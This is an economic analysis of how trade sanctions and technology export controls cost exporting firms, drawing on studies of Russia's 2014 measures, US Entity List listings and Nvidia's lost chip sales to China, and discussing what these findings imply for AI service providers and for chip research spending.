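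Basker and Kamal (2025), in *Food Fight*, studied American firms that had sold food to Russia before the 2014 ban. They too used a triple-difference design, with confidential customs data, and then measured how the damage varied with a firm's reliance on Russia. The ban reduced the probability of exporting the banned foods to Russia by 30 percentage points. The most reliant firms were significantly less likely to survive. Among the survivors, each additional standard deviation of reliance reduced revenue by 19% and total exports by 49%.

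Basker and Kamal found that the surviving firms had recovered within five years, but this understates the harm because the comparison excludes firms that closed. Some American food exporters went out of business even though the United States as a whole lost very little trade with Russia.

The Turkish and American cases show how losing a market affects exporters, but not how a government's restrictions affect its own companies, because Russia imposed the restrictions and the exporters were foreign. Aytun and colleagues think Russia picked products that Turkey relied on selling to it but that Russia could easily buy elsewhere. A government that restricts exports can instead withhold products that the target badly needs and its own companies can sell to others. These cases may also leave out some costs of export restrictions. A Turkish grower whose tomatoes Russia turns away is still a reliable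 supplier to other buyers, but a company whose own government may stop its deliveries is not. Basker and Kamal's separate work on American export controls examines a government's restrictions on its own exporters.

### Why dependence matters so much

Fixed costs are part of the reason. The chip designer in the first section's example made a profit of $20 million on sales of $110 million, and each dollar of lost sales reduced its profit by 60 cents. If it loses a market that provides 5% of its sales and finds no other buyers, its profit falls to $16.7 million. If the market provides 30%, the profit almost disappears. At 40%, the company loses $6.4 million a year and has to cut research, borrow or close.

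Firms that depend heavily on the lost market also have more sales to replace. A seller that needs new buyers for 5% of its output can pick the best offers, while one that needs them for half may have to cut its price. Finding buyers is harder still when a whole industry loses the same market, as when every Turkish tomato exporter was looking for new customers in the same months.

*Trade effects of a negative export shock on direct exporters and wholesalers* (Juust, 2021) explains that, in theory, losing one export market can affect a firm's other sales in several ways. If the firm can't produce enough for every market, the loss frees goods for the others, and sales there rise. If it has plenty of capacity, its other sales may not change. But if the lost sales had paid for working capital and investment, its other sales can fall too. The French exporters fit this last case, and the German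 firms that were less dependent on Russia look more like the first.

The type of business also matters. Juust studied Estonian firms that had sold goods that were not banned to Russia, which took 11.5% of Estonia's exports before 2014. Wholesalers, who sell other companies' products, were better at redirecting their exports than firms that exported their own. The wholesalers most dependent on Russia had the steepest fall at first but adapted over the following years. In both groups, the least productive firms lost the most. Juust's estimates combine the effects of sanctions and the Russian recession, so they are better evidence of how firms adapt than of what sanctions cost.

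### How far the findings carry over to AI services

None of these studies measures trade in AI services. Hufbauer and colleagues left out services, and most of the others used customs records, which cover goods. Whether a finding applies to AI depends on what caused the lost trade.

AI providers mostly avoid the problem with letters of credit. A manufacturer that ships a machine to Russia may wait months for a large payment, so it wants a bank's guarantee. An AI customer often pays by card every month, and the provider can cut off anyone who does not pay, so it usually loses at most a month or two of revenue. If financial sanctions stopped the customer's bank or card from working, the provider would lose the customer whether or not the service itself was legal.

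Uncertainty about the law could harm trade in AI services more than trade in goods. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and finding out who owns the business behind the account costs $300. The check costs more than the subscriber pays in a year, while the provider can block every account in a country by changing one setting. A provider that fears a fine will block them all, including customers it could lawfully serve. It has more reason to check a company that spends $5 million a year. Overcompliance would therefore hit small customers hardest, and its total cost would depend on how much of the lost revenue came from them.

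The loss would also come faster. Western governments let exporters honour contracts signed with Russia before the 2014 sanctions, which is one reason oil and gas equipment kept arriving there, according to VoxEU. An AI provider can end a service within minutes, so it may have no time to find other buyers. Monthly billing can make the loss look smaller than it is. A customer who pays $1,000 a month and would have stayed for three years is worth $36,000 in revenue, even if the contract covers only the current month.

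Restoring an AI service is as quick as cutting it off, but the customers may not return. Turkish exports of the banned products to Russia recovered relative to other trade once the ban ended, which is encouraging. But a grocer who has bought Moroccan tomatoes for two years can go back to Turkish ones with the next order, while a company that has rebuilt its software around another AI model has less reason to go back, particularly if it expects another ban. A chatbot subscriber may be able to return as easily as the grocer.

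An AI company should have an easier time finding other customers than the French exporters did, at least while servers are scarce. It sells much the same service everywhere, needs no new freight routes, and can switch its servers from foreign to domestic requests the same day.

Farmer's ratio of 5 cents of national income per dollar of lost exports should not be applied to AI, because it measures what workers lose by moving to jobs that pay slightly less. The AI company in the previous section lost $3 billion of foreign sales and, with no recovery, $1.8 billion of contribution margin. At 5 cents per dollar, the national loss would be only $150 million. Even if the company regained 80% of the margin from other customers, it would still be $360 million short, more than twice the ratio's estimate. Foreign shareholders might bear part of that shortfall, but the ratio omits domestic owners' losses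 too.

The finding on dependence applies most directly to AI, because it follows from fixed costs and not from anything specific to tomatoes or machinery. An AI developer's training and research costs do not fall when it loses access to a country. The German results suggest that losing a country that provided 3% of its revenue would hardly affect its total sales after a few years, but the American food exporters are a better comparison if the country provided 30%.

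## American firms under technology export controls

Two studies measure how US export controls affect the American firms subject to them. Crosignani and colleagues followed companies whose Chinese customers were added to a US control list. In a US Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied exporters affected by the 2014 US controls on Russia. In both cases, the firms also lost business that the controls did not forbid.

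### Finding the affected suppliers

Customs records are organised by product and country, but the Entity List names organisations, so anyone studying it needs to know who supplies whom. Crosignani and colleagues collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from official listing notices. They used the Entity List, a list of military buyers and the less restrictive Unverified List, which names buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. They found 92 of these organisations, with 358 suppliers, in FactSet Revere, a commercial database that compiles business relationships from company filings, press releases and news reports. Of those suppliers, 176 were still supplying the Chinese firm around the time of its listing. The share-price analysis covers 156 affected suppliers and the analysis of company accounts covers 126, mostly makers of electronics and industrial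 machinery.

BIS listed these firms at different times, which can bias an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. A supplier affected in 2015 might serve as the comparison for one affected in 2017 while the first supplier's sales were still falling. Crosignani and colleagues therefore built a separate data set for each round of listings, containing only the newly affected suppliers and firms that no listing had yet affected. They stacked these data sets to estimate one average effect.

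Chinese firms made up 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers and 5.8% of the comparison firms' customers. If Chinese buyers were turning away from American suppliers during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, the affected suppliers would have lost more business than the comparison firms even without the listings. Crosignani and colleagues think the trade war is an unlikely explanation, because its tariffs did not single out particular companies and the comparison firms exported to China too.

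Another choice may make the estimated losses too large. BIS often lists a Chinese company in stages, adding subsidiaries later. For the analysis of accounts, Crosignani and colleagues kept only suppliers whose shares reacted worst to the first stage, which removed 17 of 156 cases. They wanted to leave out listings that hardly mattered to the supplier, but the rule also makes suppliers that suffered more likely to stay in the sample. They report similar but less precise results when all the cases are included.

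### Fewer customers and no replacements

The table shows the average change at affected suppliers in the three years after a listing, relative to the comparison firms. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% | −14% to −3% |
| Earnings before interest and taxes | −25% | −50% to 0% |
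| Employees | −6.6% | −12% to −1% |
| Capital spending | +14% | −2% to +29% |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% | −6% to +142% |
| New Chinese customers | −41% | −56% to −20% |
| All customers | −13% | −24% to 0% |
| American customers | −9% | −23% to +7% |

The figure for new Chinese customers differs from the 60 to 68% in the paper's text. The paper's coefficients correspond to a fall of 38 to 41%, and the larger numbers come from converting them as if they were positive. The same mistake appears in *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary that the four economists wrote for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

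Even with the correction, the fall in new customers had a larger effect than the rise in ended relationships. An affected supplier gained about 1.2 Chinese customers a year on average and lost about 0.5 that were not on any list. A 41% fall in new customers is therefore about half a customer a year, roughly twice the effect of a 50% rise in endings. These missing customers would not appear as a loss in a company's accounts, because the business never began.

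Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers replaced their Chinese customers within three years. The number of American customers did not rise, and neither did the share of customers in the European Union or in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia. American customers became a larger share of the total only because the total shrank.

This is good evidence that new customers were hard to find, but it does not give the recovery rate, r, in the formula for a seller's loss, because FactSet's data count customers, not their spending. If an existing American customer doubled its orders, the supplier would regain revenue without forming a new relationship. The fall in revenue suggests that such orders didn't make up for the whole loss, but they may have made up for part of it.

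The estimated 13% fall in total customers is also larger than the loss of China alone would explain, since a supplier with 9.4% of its customers in China would lose only that share by dropping all of them. The range around the estimate is wide enough for the difference to be chance, but the suppliers may also have lost customers outside China.

Capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment, did not fall. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the controls forced firms to cut staff in the short term without much changing their long-term prospects. Some of the spending may have gone to factories already under construction. Capital spending also excludes most research spending, which is central to the dispute over chip makers' lost sales.

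Banks became more cautious about lending to suppliers affected by the export controls. Crosignani and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve records of loans from 38 large banks to 331 exporters, 71 of them affected. Term loans, which a company borrows for a fixed period, fell by 47% at affected suppliers, with a range of 13 to 67%. Credit lines, which a company can draw on as needed, did not change significantly. The banks also charged affected suppliers higher interest margins and lent to them for shorter periods. They would have had little reason to charge more if the suppliers had just wanted to borrow less.

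### What $130 billion of market value means

The $130 billion estimate of the suppliers' lost market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) starts from their average abnormal return of minus 2.5%. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant abnormal fall in the ten days before the announcement, so the news seems to have surprised investors. Most of the fall came in the first few days afterwards, and the loss persisted for at least twenty days. Returns varied widely, and in about a quarter of cases the supplier's shares did at least 2% better than predicted.

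The fall averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $134 billion across 156 suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues report the total as $130 billion.

This total is rough. An average loss of $857 million from a 2.5% fall implies an average market value of about $34 billion, but the median affected supplier in the accounts data had assets of only $1.9 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for most of the total. One Chinese customer usually matters less to them than to a small supplier, and if their shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high. It could also be too low, because the 156 suppliers went through 250 listings and the calculation counts only one per supplier. Statistical error alone could put the total anywhere between $80 billion and $200 billion, because the 95% range of the fall is 1.5 to 3.8% for the period ending two days after the announcement.

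The $130 billion loss accumulated through listings between 2010 and 2022. Gupta, Borges and Leonard Palazzi, in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, mistakenly link it to the chip controls of 7 October 2022. They also report that an index of the 30 largest American chip companies fell 8% after the October announcement and later recovered. The controls may still have had a cost, since the shares might have risen further without them.

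A share price reflects expected future profits, so a fall in the price does not itself reduce the company's cash, although it may make it harder for the company to raise more money.

Adding market losses to lost revenue is a mistake, because the lost sales are the reason the shares fell. The hypothetical chip designer from the first section lost $10 million of revenue a year, and with it $6 million of contribution margin. If investors expect this to continue for three years and discount future profits at 8% a year, the designer's market value should fall by about $15 million, ignoring tax. If they expect it to continue forever, the fall should be $75 million. Adding the $15 million to the $30 million of revenue lost over three years would give $45 million, which counts the same lost sales twice.

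The measured 2.5% fall in share prices also suggests that investors expected the suppliers to recover, unless they failed to foresee how far earnings would drop. If a company is worth 25 times its annual profit, losing a quarter of that profit permanently should lower its share price by about a quarter, while losing it for only three years should lower it by about 3%.

The $130 billion also leaves out any gains to shareholders of American companies that compete with the listed firms. In October 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chip company, and two days later the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua had stolen trade secrets from the American memory-chip maker Micron. Jinhua's American suppliers lost a customer, but the listing also held back a potential competitor of Micron's.

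### The 2014 controls on Russia

Basker and Kamal used records of American export transactions that include each product's control classification. They found that the share of exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and that the firms selling controlled products vary widely in size.

This doubling does not mean that lost sales doubled, because controlled products are not necessarily banned. In 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), $152.6 billion of exports had a control classification but needed no licence. Only $6.5 billion left under a BIS licence, and another $14.3 billion under licence exceptions.

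Compliance work can still make permitted sales more expensive. *Export Controls and the Economics of National Security* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) combined licensing data with a trade model and found substantial costs of exporting controlled goods and entering new markets with them, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*. The effects were larger for sales to countries that don't belong to the same export-control agreements as the United States, by the equivalent of export costs about 16 to 34% higher (15 to 29 log points). These percentages measure the difficulty of selling, not the share of sales lost.

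Basker and Kamal studied how a new control affects exporters by treating the 2014 restrictions on Russia as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some firms and spares others. The United States imposed the restrictions because of Russia's conduct in Ukraine, not because of how these exporters were doing, so if the affected firms then did worse than others, the controls are a likely cause.

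The affected firms became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia, as the government intended. But they also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. A lower payroll can mean fewer workers, lower pay or both.

Export controls can reach beyond their purpose. In August 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to export certain equipment for Russian deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale projects (BIS, 2014). According to the law firm Barnes Richardson (2014), an exporter needed a licence even if it was "unable to determine" whether the equipment would go to such a project, and BIS would generally refuse. A manufacturer could therefore lose a sale to a Russian wholesaler because the wholesaler did not know who its buyers would be.

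The fall in oil prices in late 2014 complicates any study of this period, because drilling companies around the world cut their orders. If many of the affected firms sold oil equipment, their payrolls and exports to other countries would have fallen even without controls. Comparing them with other exporters removes this effect only if those exporters depended on oil about as much.

### Overcompliance or lost scale

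Firms may lose lawful sales because they are too cautious, or because losing one market makes them less competitive in the rest. Clearer rules and faster licensing could reduce excessive caution, but a company that has lost scale needs other buyers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the government may have to support domestic demand for the restricted products.

Overcompliance is consistent with much of what happened to the American suppliers of Chinese firms. An American exporter may be liable if its customer passes controlled goods on to a listed company, so an unlisted Chinese buyer poses a legal risk that a German buyer usually doesn't. But the rise in ended relationships is barely distinguishable from zero in some of the comparisons, and FactSet does not record which side ended them. Some Chinese companies may have seen Huawei lose its American suppliers and switched to suppliers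 that Washington could not restrict, in which case the American firms lost lawful customers without being overcautious.

The fall in sales to countries other than Russia looks more like an effect of lost scale. With fewer sales to cover its fixed costs, a firm may raise prices or cut marketing, and so lose buyers elsewhere. Tighter bank credit could have a similar effect. Capital spending held steady at suppliers of Chinese firms, which is evidence that such effects were not severe, at least over three years.

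Basker and Kamal's other study, of American food exporters, makes caution a more plausible part of the explanation. After Russia banned their products in 2014, these exporters sold more to neighbouring countries, though not enough to offset their losses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's abstract. The firms affected by American controls that year sold less to other countries. Both groups lost business in Russia, but only the firms under American controls had to worry that a buyer in a neighbouring country might send the goods on to Russia. The comparison is far from exact, because food is easier to resell than specialised equipment and oil prices may have hurt the equipment makers.

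A breakdown by destination would help to show why the controlled firms' sales fell. Fear of re-export is the more likely cause if sales fell mainly in countries such as Kazakhstan, from which goods can easily reach Russia, while lost scale or tighter credit is more likely if they fell just as much in Canada. The evidence so far does not support a single mechanism, and both may have been at work.

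Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, blames American firms' lost revenue on the difficulty of finding customers outside China. He is wary of subsidies as a remedy because they might waste public money on a company such as Intel, which is far behind the leaders. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that controls cost American firms sales and profits, but argue that the firms' position relative to competitors matters more. They see a greater danger in foreign suppliers taking over the business and helping China catch up, so they argue that allies should impose the same controls. Allied controls would stop those suppliers from taking the orders, but would not restore American firms' sales to China.

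### AI companies outside the data

An AI company that sells access to its models would probably appear in neither study. Crosignani and colleagues need a share price or published accounts, which a privately held developer may not have. A large technology group has both, but the loss of an AI customer would be hard to see among its other business. Basker and Kamal's export records can include privately held manufacturers, but customs records no shipment when a foreign customer uses a model over the internet. FactSet's data would also leave out most of the individuals and small firms that subscribe to AI services.

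Slow losses to new competitors are hard to see in either study. Crosignani and colleagues follow firms for only three years. The Russian controls are old enough for a longer study, but Russia is a much smaller market than China and less likely to produce new competitors.

If overcompliance caused most of the losses, an AI provider would mainly lose lawful customers in the restricted country and in places from which people could resell access. If lost scale caused them, the provider would have less money to develop its next model and so could lose customers everywhere, though that is less likely while servers are scarce.

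## Chip makers' lost sales and the dispute over research spending

Opponents of chip controls argue that American companies that lose their Chinese sales will have less money and less reason to develop better chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has given figures for much of what it lost in China. Those figures show that the lost sales were large but seem to have done little to limit the company's research.

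### What Nvidia lost in China

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip that the company had built for that market to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge would have been $5.5 billion if the company had not reused about $1 billion of materials, according to Fortune (2025). For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast another $8 billion of lost revenue.

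| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Restricted AI chips sold to China | Sales Nvidia said it missed or might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None | $8 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $0.05 billion | $2 billion to $5 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Less than $0.9 billion | No figure |

The $50 million for October 2025 comes from TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Fortune (2025) reported that the missed sales for that quarter are what Nvidia thought it could ship if political obstacles disappeared.

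The losses for the first two quarters add up to $10.5 billion, so Nvidia's revenue would have been about 12% higher without the licence rule. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to this total would probably count many of the same chips twice. For example, if Nvidia spent $4.5 billion making H20s that would have sold for $10.5 billion, and could neither sell nor reuse them, it would lose the $4.5 billion it spent and the $6 billion profit it expected. The $10.5 billion in lost revenue already includes both amounts.

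The size of Nvidia's sales to China also depends on how they are counted. In the quarter to July 2025, sales billed to addresses in China were $2.8 billion, according to Fortune (2025), while direct customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong bought $4.0 billion. A year later, the second figure had almost doubled to $7.9 billion, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026). Nvidia can still sell gaming and workstation chips in China, but the division that includes them had sales of only $7.2 billion worldwide. Unless Chinese customers bought nearly all of that, some of the $7.9 billion must have been for data-centre equipment. The buyers may have built that equipment into servers for use outside China, so the increase does not mean that Nvidia's Chinese AI business had recovered.

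The United States began granting licences for some H20 sales to China in August 2025, and for small quantities of the more powerful H200 in February 2026, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of the H200s that its licences allow and has taken a further $0.4 billion charge. These lost sales are a cost of the American controls if Beijing blocked the chips because the controls had made American supply look unreliable, but not if it would have blocked them anyway. There is some evidence of a connection. After American legislators proposed mandatory features in AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it.

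The H200 licences also require an inspection in the United States, so Nvidia owes a 25% import tariff on the chips before it can send them to China. The Treasury collects the tariff, so it is a loss to the company but not to the country. It is much like the export tax in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, which benefits the sender by raising the price the rival pays, but Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers.

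### How much Nvidia could sell elsewhere

Nvidia's revenue has more than doubled in a year without sales to China's data centres. In the quarter to October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. It expects revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no AI chip sales to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Losing China may still have cost Nvidia money, depending on whether it could sell the same chips, or use the same factory time, elsewhere.

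Nvidia could do little with the H20s it had already made. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live thought they were unlikely to sell in other markets because they had only about 14% of the computing speed of one of Nvidia's high-end chips. A steep discount might have attracted buyers, but could also have taken sales from better Nvidia products. Fortune reported that the company did sell some of the stock outside China in the following quarter, for a benefit of $180 million. This was 4% of the original charge.

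Nvidia may be able to replace lost sales of H20s it had not yet made with sales of other AI chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", meaning the AI chips that cloud companies rent to their customers (Nvidia 2025). The company still reported supply constraints in August 2026. If H20s need the same factory time, memory and packaging as Nvidia's other AI chips, each H20 it does not make frees supplies for a chip that another customer is waiting for.

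The cost depends heavily on how much of the lost margin a chip maker recovers. Suppose Nvidia would have sold $8 billion of chips to China each quarter at a contribution margin of 60%. It would lose $4.8 billion a quarter if it recovered none of that margin, but $0.48 billion if it recovered 90% by making other chips for other customers.

The true recovery rate was probably below 100%. If Nvidia could have earned more by using the capacity for other customers, it would have had good reason to stop making H20s before Washington intervened. Instead, it kept asking for permission to sell more advanced chips to China. But it may have been willing to earn less there for a time to stop Chinese developers from getting used to a rival's chips.

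Recovery will also become harder as supply catches up with demand. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

Some customers already appear to lack money or electricity, and not only chips. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that OpenAI will use. It has also made $36 billion of commitments to AI cloud companies to buy computing capacity that they cannot sell to others. Nvidia would have less need to take these risks if every chip had a buyer with the money to pay for it and a place to run it. If other customers lack either, sales to Chinese buyers who have both would bring in extra revenue, so the recovery rate would be lower.

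Nvidia has also warned that it could miss a $50 billion opportunity in China, according to Computer Weekly. This figure is a poor estimate of the cost of the controls because it is the size of a market, before subtracting production costs, rivals' sales and whatever Nvidia earns by selling elsewhere. Nvidia also has a reason to stress its losses, because it is asking the government to relax the rules.

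### ITIF's simulation of a full break

*Decoupling Risks*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in November 2025, simulates the effect on the American chip industry of losing 10%, 25%, 50% or all of its revenue from China. The 10% case represents sales lost through the Entity List. The 100% case represents a complete break between the two countries, which goes far beyond existing controls.

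The $77 billion first-year loss in the last case is the American share of China's chip purchases in 2024. China bought $151 billion of chips that year, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. ITIF assumes that these companies lose all of this revenue and sell none of the chips elsewhere. Other countries' companies take over the sales in proportion to their existing market shares, with $21 billion going to South Korean firms and $9 billion to Chinese ones.

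ITIF then assumes that companies keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research and development, as they did in 2024. On that assumption, research spending falls by about $14 billion, from $56 billion to $43 billion. A Boston Consulting Group study that ITIF cites put the fall at $12 billion, or 30%.

The result changes in proportion to the strength of the link. If research spending falls by e% for every 1% fall in revenue, then

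lost research = e × 17.7% × lost revenue

ITIF's assumption is that e equals 1. The table applies smaller values to the same lost revenue.

| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost | Research lost if e = 1 (ITIF) | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
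| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion |

Sales to other customers would reduce these losses further. If e is 0.5 and companies recover half the lost revenue elsewhere, a full break would cut research spending by only $3.4 billion, or 6%.

ITIF calls its assumption conservative because it expects that when sales fall, companies will cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue drops. They may well cut it by a smaller percentage, because a company that abandons a half-finished chip design wastes the work it has already paid for. ITIF's own figures are consistent with this. In 2024, when world chip sales grew by 19%, American companies spent a smaller share of revenue on research than their ten-year average of 18.3%. One year is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that research spending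 changes more sharply than sales.

ITIF's scenarios do not seem to exaggerate how much revenue controls can block. The $8 billion that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter is more than the whole industry loses in a year in the 10% case. ITIF's assumption that lost revenue reduces research spending is much less certain. By ITIF's rule, Nvidia's $10.5 billion of lost sales in the first half of its 2026 financial year would have reduced its research spending by $1.9 billion. Nvidia spent $8.3 billion on research in those six months and $24.2 billion on buying back its own shares. It could have paid for another $1.9 billion of research by buying back slightly fewer shares, so a lack of cash is unlikely to have limited its research.

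The simulation's job losses depend on a similar assumption. ITIF found no way to determine how employment responds to sales, so it assumed that the two fall in proportion. A full break then eliminates more than 80,000 of the industry's 345,000 jobs. ITIF counts almost 500,000 more lost jobs elsewhere, because the industry's trade association estimates that each chip job supports 5.7 others. At the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied, employment fell by about three-quarters as much as revenue. At that rate, the industry would lose about 64,000 jobs, though the estimates for both employment and revenue have wide ranges.

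The larger total also treats every lost job as a loss to the economy. In their study of sanctions, Hufbauer and colleagues assumed instead that displaced workers would find other jobs at somewhat lower pay. That assumption is more realistic over several years, at least when unemployment is low.

Ten years after a full break, American companies in the simulation spend $78 billion on research, which is more than the $56 billion they spent in 2024 but less than the $95 billion they would have spent without the break. The simulation leaves out the danger that ITIF warns about most, which is that less research would make American chips worse and lead companies to lose further sales. If that happened, the long-term losses could be larger than ITIF's figures, even if research spending depended less on revenue than ITIF assumes.

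### Research spending after the controls

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper by Andreas Schumacher published by the think tank CSIS, examines actual research spending at the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024. Schumacher used managers' statements on earnings calls to decide which companies the controls had affected. He then compared research spending in the two years before each round of controls with spending in the two years after.

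Companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending by 68%, while the others increased theirs by 27%. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, both groups' spending rose by about 30%, and patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. Schumacher could not repeat the patent comparison for 2022 because patent offices take 18 months to publish applications. He found no managers who said the controls had reduced innovation.

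This is strong evidence against a collapse in research, but not against a smaller loss. Schumacher's most convincing explanation for the large increase after 2022 is that the AI boom may have caused it. The controls covered the chips that AI data centres needed and the machines that make them. Less than two months after the controls began, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for those products soared. The companies that lost Chinese sales were therefore often the ones that gained most from the boom.

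If the boom alone would have increased the affected companies' research spending by 80%, the actual increase of 68% means the controls left spending 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. If the boom alone would have increased it by 60%, spending was 5% higher than it would have been without the controls. The comparison with the other companies cannot show which case is correct, because most of them benefited less from AI.

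The 2019 figures are a better test because the listing of Huawei came well before the boom. They show no difference in research spending, but the groups were small, so differences between individual companies could easily hide a modest effect. The patent figures are weak evidence either way, because many inventions patented within two years of the listing must have come from research that had started earlier.

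Subsidies are a weaker explanation for the gap after 2022. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed that year, offered chip companies tens of billions of dollars, mainly to build factories in the United States. CSIS suggests that the promise of government support may have encouraged companies to invest before much money arrived. That could have raised research spending at both groups, but it would explain the much larger rise at affected companies only if the subsidies favoured them. Designers such as Nvidia, which do not run their own chip factories, had less to gain from subsidies for building them.

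The choice of companies may also have made the results look better. Schumacher used the index as it stood at the end of the period, so his figures would leave out any company that had shrunk enough to drop out of it. Managers may not mention a small loss on an earnings call, so some of the "unaffected" companies could also have lost sales. That would make the groups look more alike than they were.

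He gave each company equal weight so that the largest would not dominate the average, but a company with unusually fast growth still could. If nine companies in a group of ten increase research spending by 50% and the tenth by 230%, the average is 68%, although no company is close to that figure. A median, or an average without the fastest-growing company, would show whether the increase was widespread.

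The controls were also weaker during those two years than they later became. Nvidia kept selling slower chips designed for China until the licence rule of April 2025, so the affected companies had lost only part of their Chinese business. CSIS's findings make it hard to argue that the limited controls of 2022 seriously damaged research at the leading companies, but they don't contradict ITIF's simulation of a full break, because nothing close to one had happened.

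Nvidia's research spending has kept rising since it lost the H20 business. In the quarter to July 2026, its research costs were $7.1 billion, 64% more than a year earlier, mostly because it spent more on computing power for its researchers. Revenue rose by 106% over the same period, so research fell from about 9% of revenue to about 7%. ITIF's 17.7% is an industry average and greatly overstates how much of an extra dollar of sales Nvidia spends on research.

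### When lost sales reduce research

Sales can affect research by providing cash to fund it or by determining how much a successful product will earn. A company may respond to one of these effects and hardly at all to the other.

Cash from sales matters most to companies that have trouble raising money elsewhere. Lenders are wary of paying for research because a half-finished chip design, unlike a factory, would sell for little if the borrower defaulted. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied research spending at American high-tech companies during and after the boom of the 1990s. At young companies, spending rose and fell with cash flow and with money raised by selling new shares. They found no significant effect of either at mature companies. The effect at young companies was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most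 of that decade's research boom.

Nvidia, publicly traded since 1999, is one of the mature companies. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, about four times what it had spent on research in the previous quarter. It had also borrowed $25 billion in June. With that much money to spare, Nvidia can pay for any project it expects to be worthwhile.

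But the size of the market affects which projects are worthwhile. Suppose a new chip costs $1 billion to design and would earn a contribution margin of $1.2 billion, including $300 million from China. Without China it would earn only $900 million, so even a company with unlimited cash would cancel it. If the chip would instead earn $20 billion, including $5 billion from China, the company would go ahead either way. Losing a market therefore endangers projects that were barely profitable or intended mainly for that market.

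Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, found evidence of this effect among French exporters. They measured how demand changed in the foreign markets where each firm already sold. These changes depended on conditions abroad and not on the firm's own success, which helped them separate the effect of a larger market on innovation from the effect of innovation on sales. When demand grew, all kinds of firms quickly sold more and hired more people. Patenting increased only two to five years later, and mostly at firms that were already more productive.

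The French results are a reason for caution about both sides of the dispute. CSIS followed companies for only two years after each set of controls, which may be too short to see how a smaller market affects innovation. In the French results, productive firms responded most, so a leading chip company's wealth does not protect its research from a loss of customers. But new projects depend on total expected demand. If orders from American data centres grow by more than Chinese orders fall, Nvidia still has a larger market than before. Losing China would then mainly make its research smaller than it could have been, and the effect would become more serious if the AI boom ended.

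Research spending depends much more on current sales at a young company with little cash. A hypothetical start-up sells $50 million of chips a year, 30% of them to China, and keeps half of its revenue after production costs. It spends $24 million of that $25 million on research. Losing its sales to China would take away $7.5 million, and the company would have to cut research by more than a quarter unless it found other buyers or persuaded investors to cover the gap. An AI developer that depends on investors to pay for its research resembles this start-up more than Nvidia, even if its revenue is large.

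An established maker of chip machinery may fall between the two. It can draw on savings for a few years, but if it sold 40% of its machines to Chinese factories and its other customers already have enough, the controls take away much of the market for its next machine. Its managers may then decide to develop fewer machines, even though they could afford to continue. The same dollar loss in sales can therefore harm research much more at one company than at another. The harm is likely to be smallest at a rich company with other buyers waiting, as Nvidia has been for most of the time since the H20 rule.

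## Who supplies the buyers that are cut off

A sale that an American company has to refuse may go to a seller in a third country, to a seller in the target country, or to nobody. The American company loses the same revenue this year in each case, but a competitor that fills the order can use the money to develop its next product.

### Chipmaking machines from Europe and Japan

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies four rounds of US controls on sales to China between June 2020 and November 2023. These controls applied to all Chinese buyers of certain chips and machines, not just listed companies. The paper uses monthly data on exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

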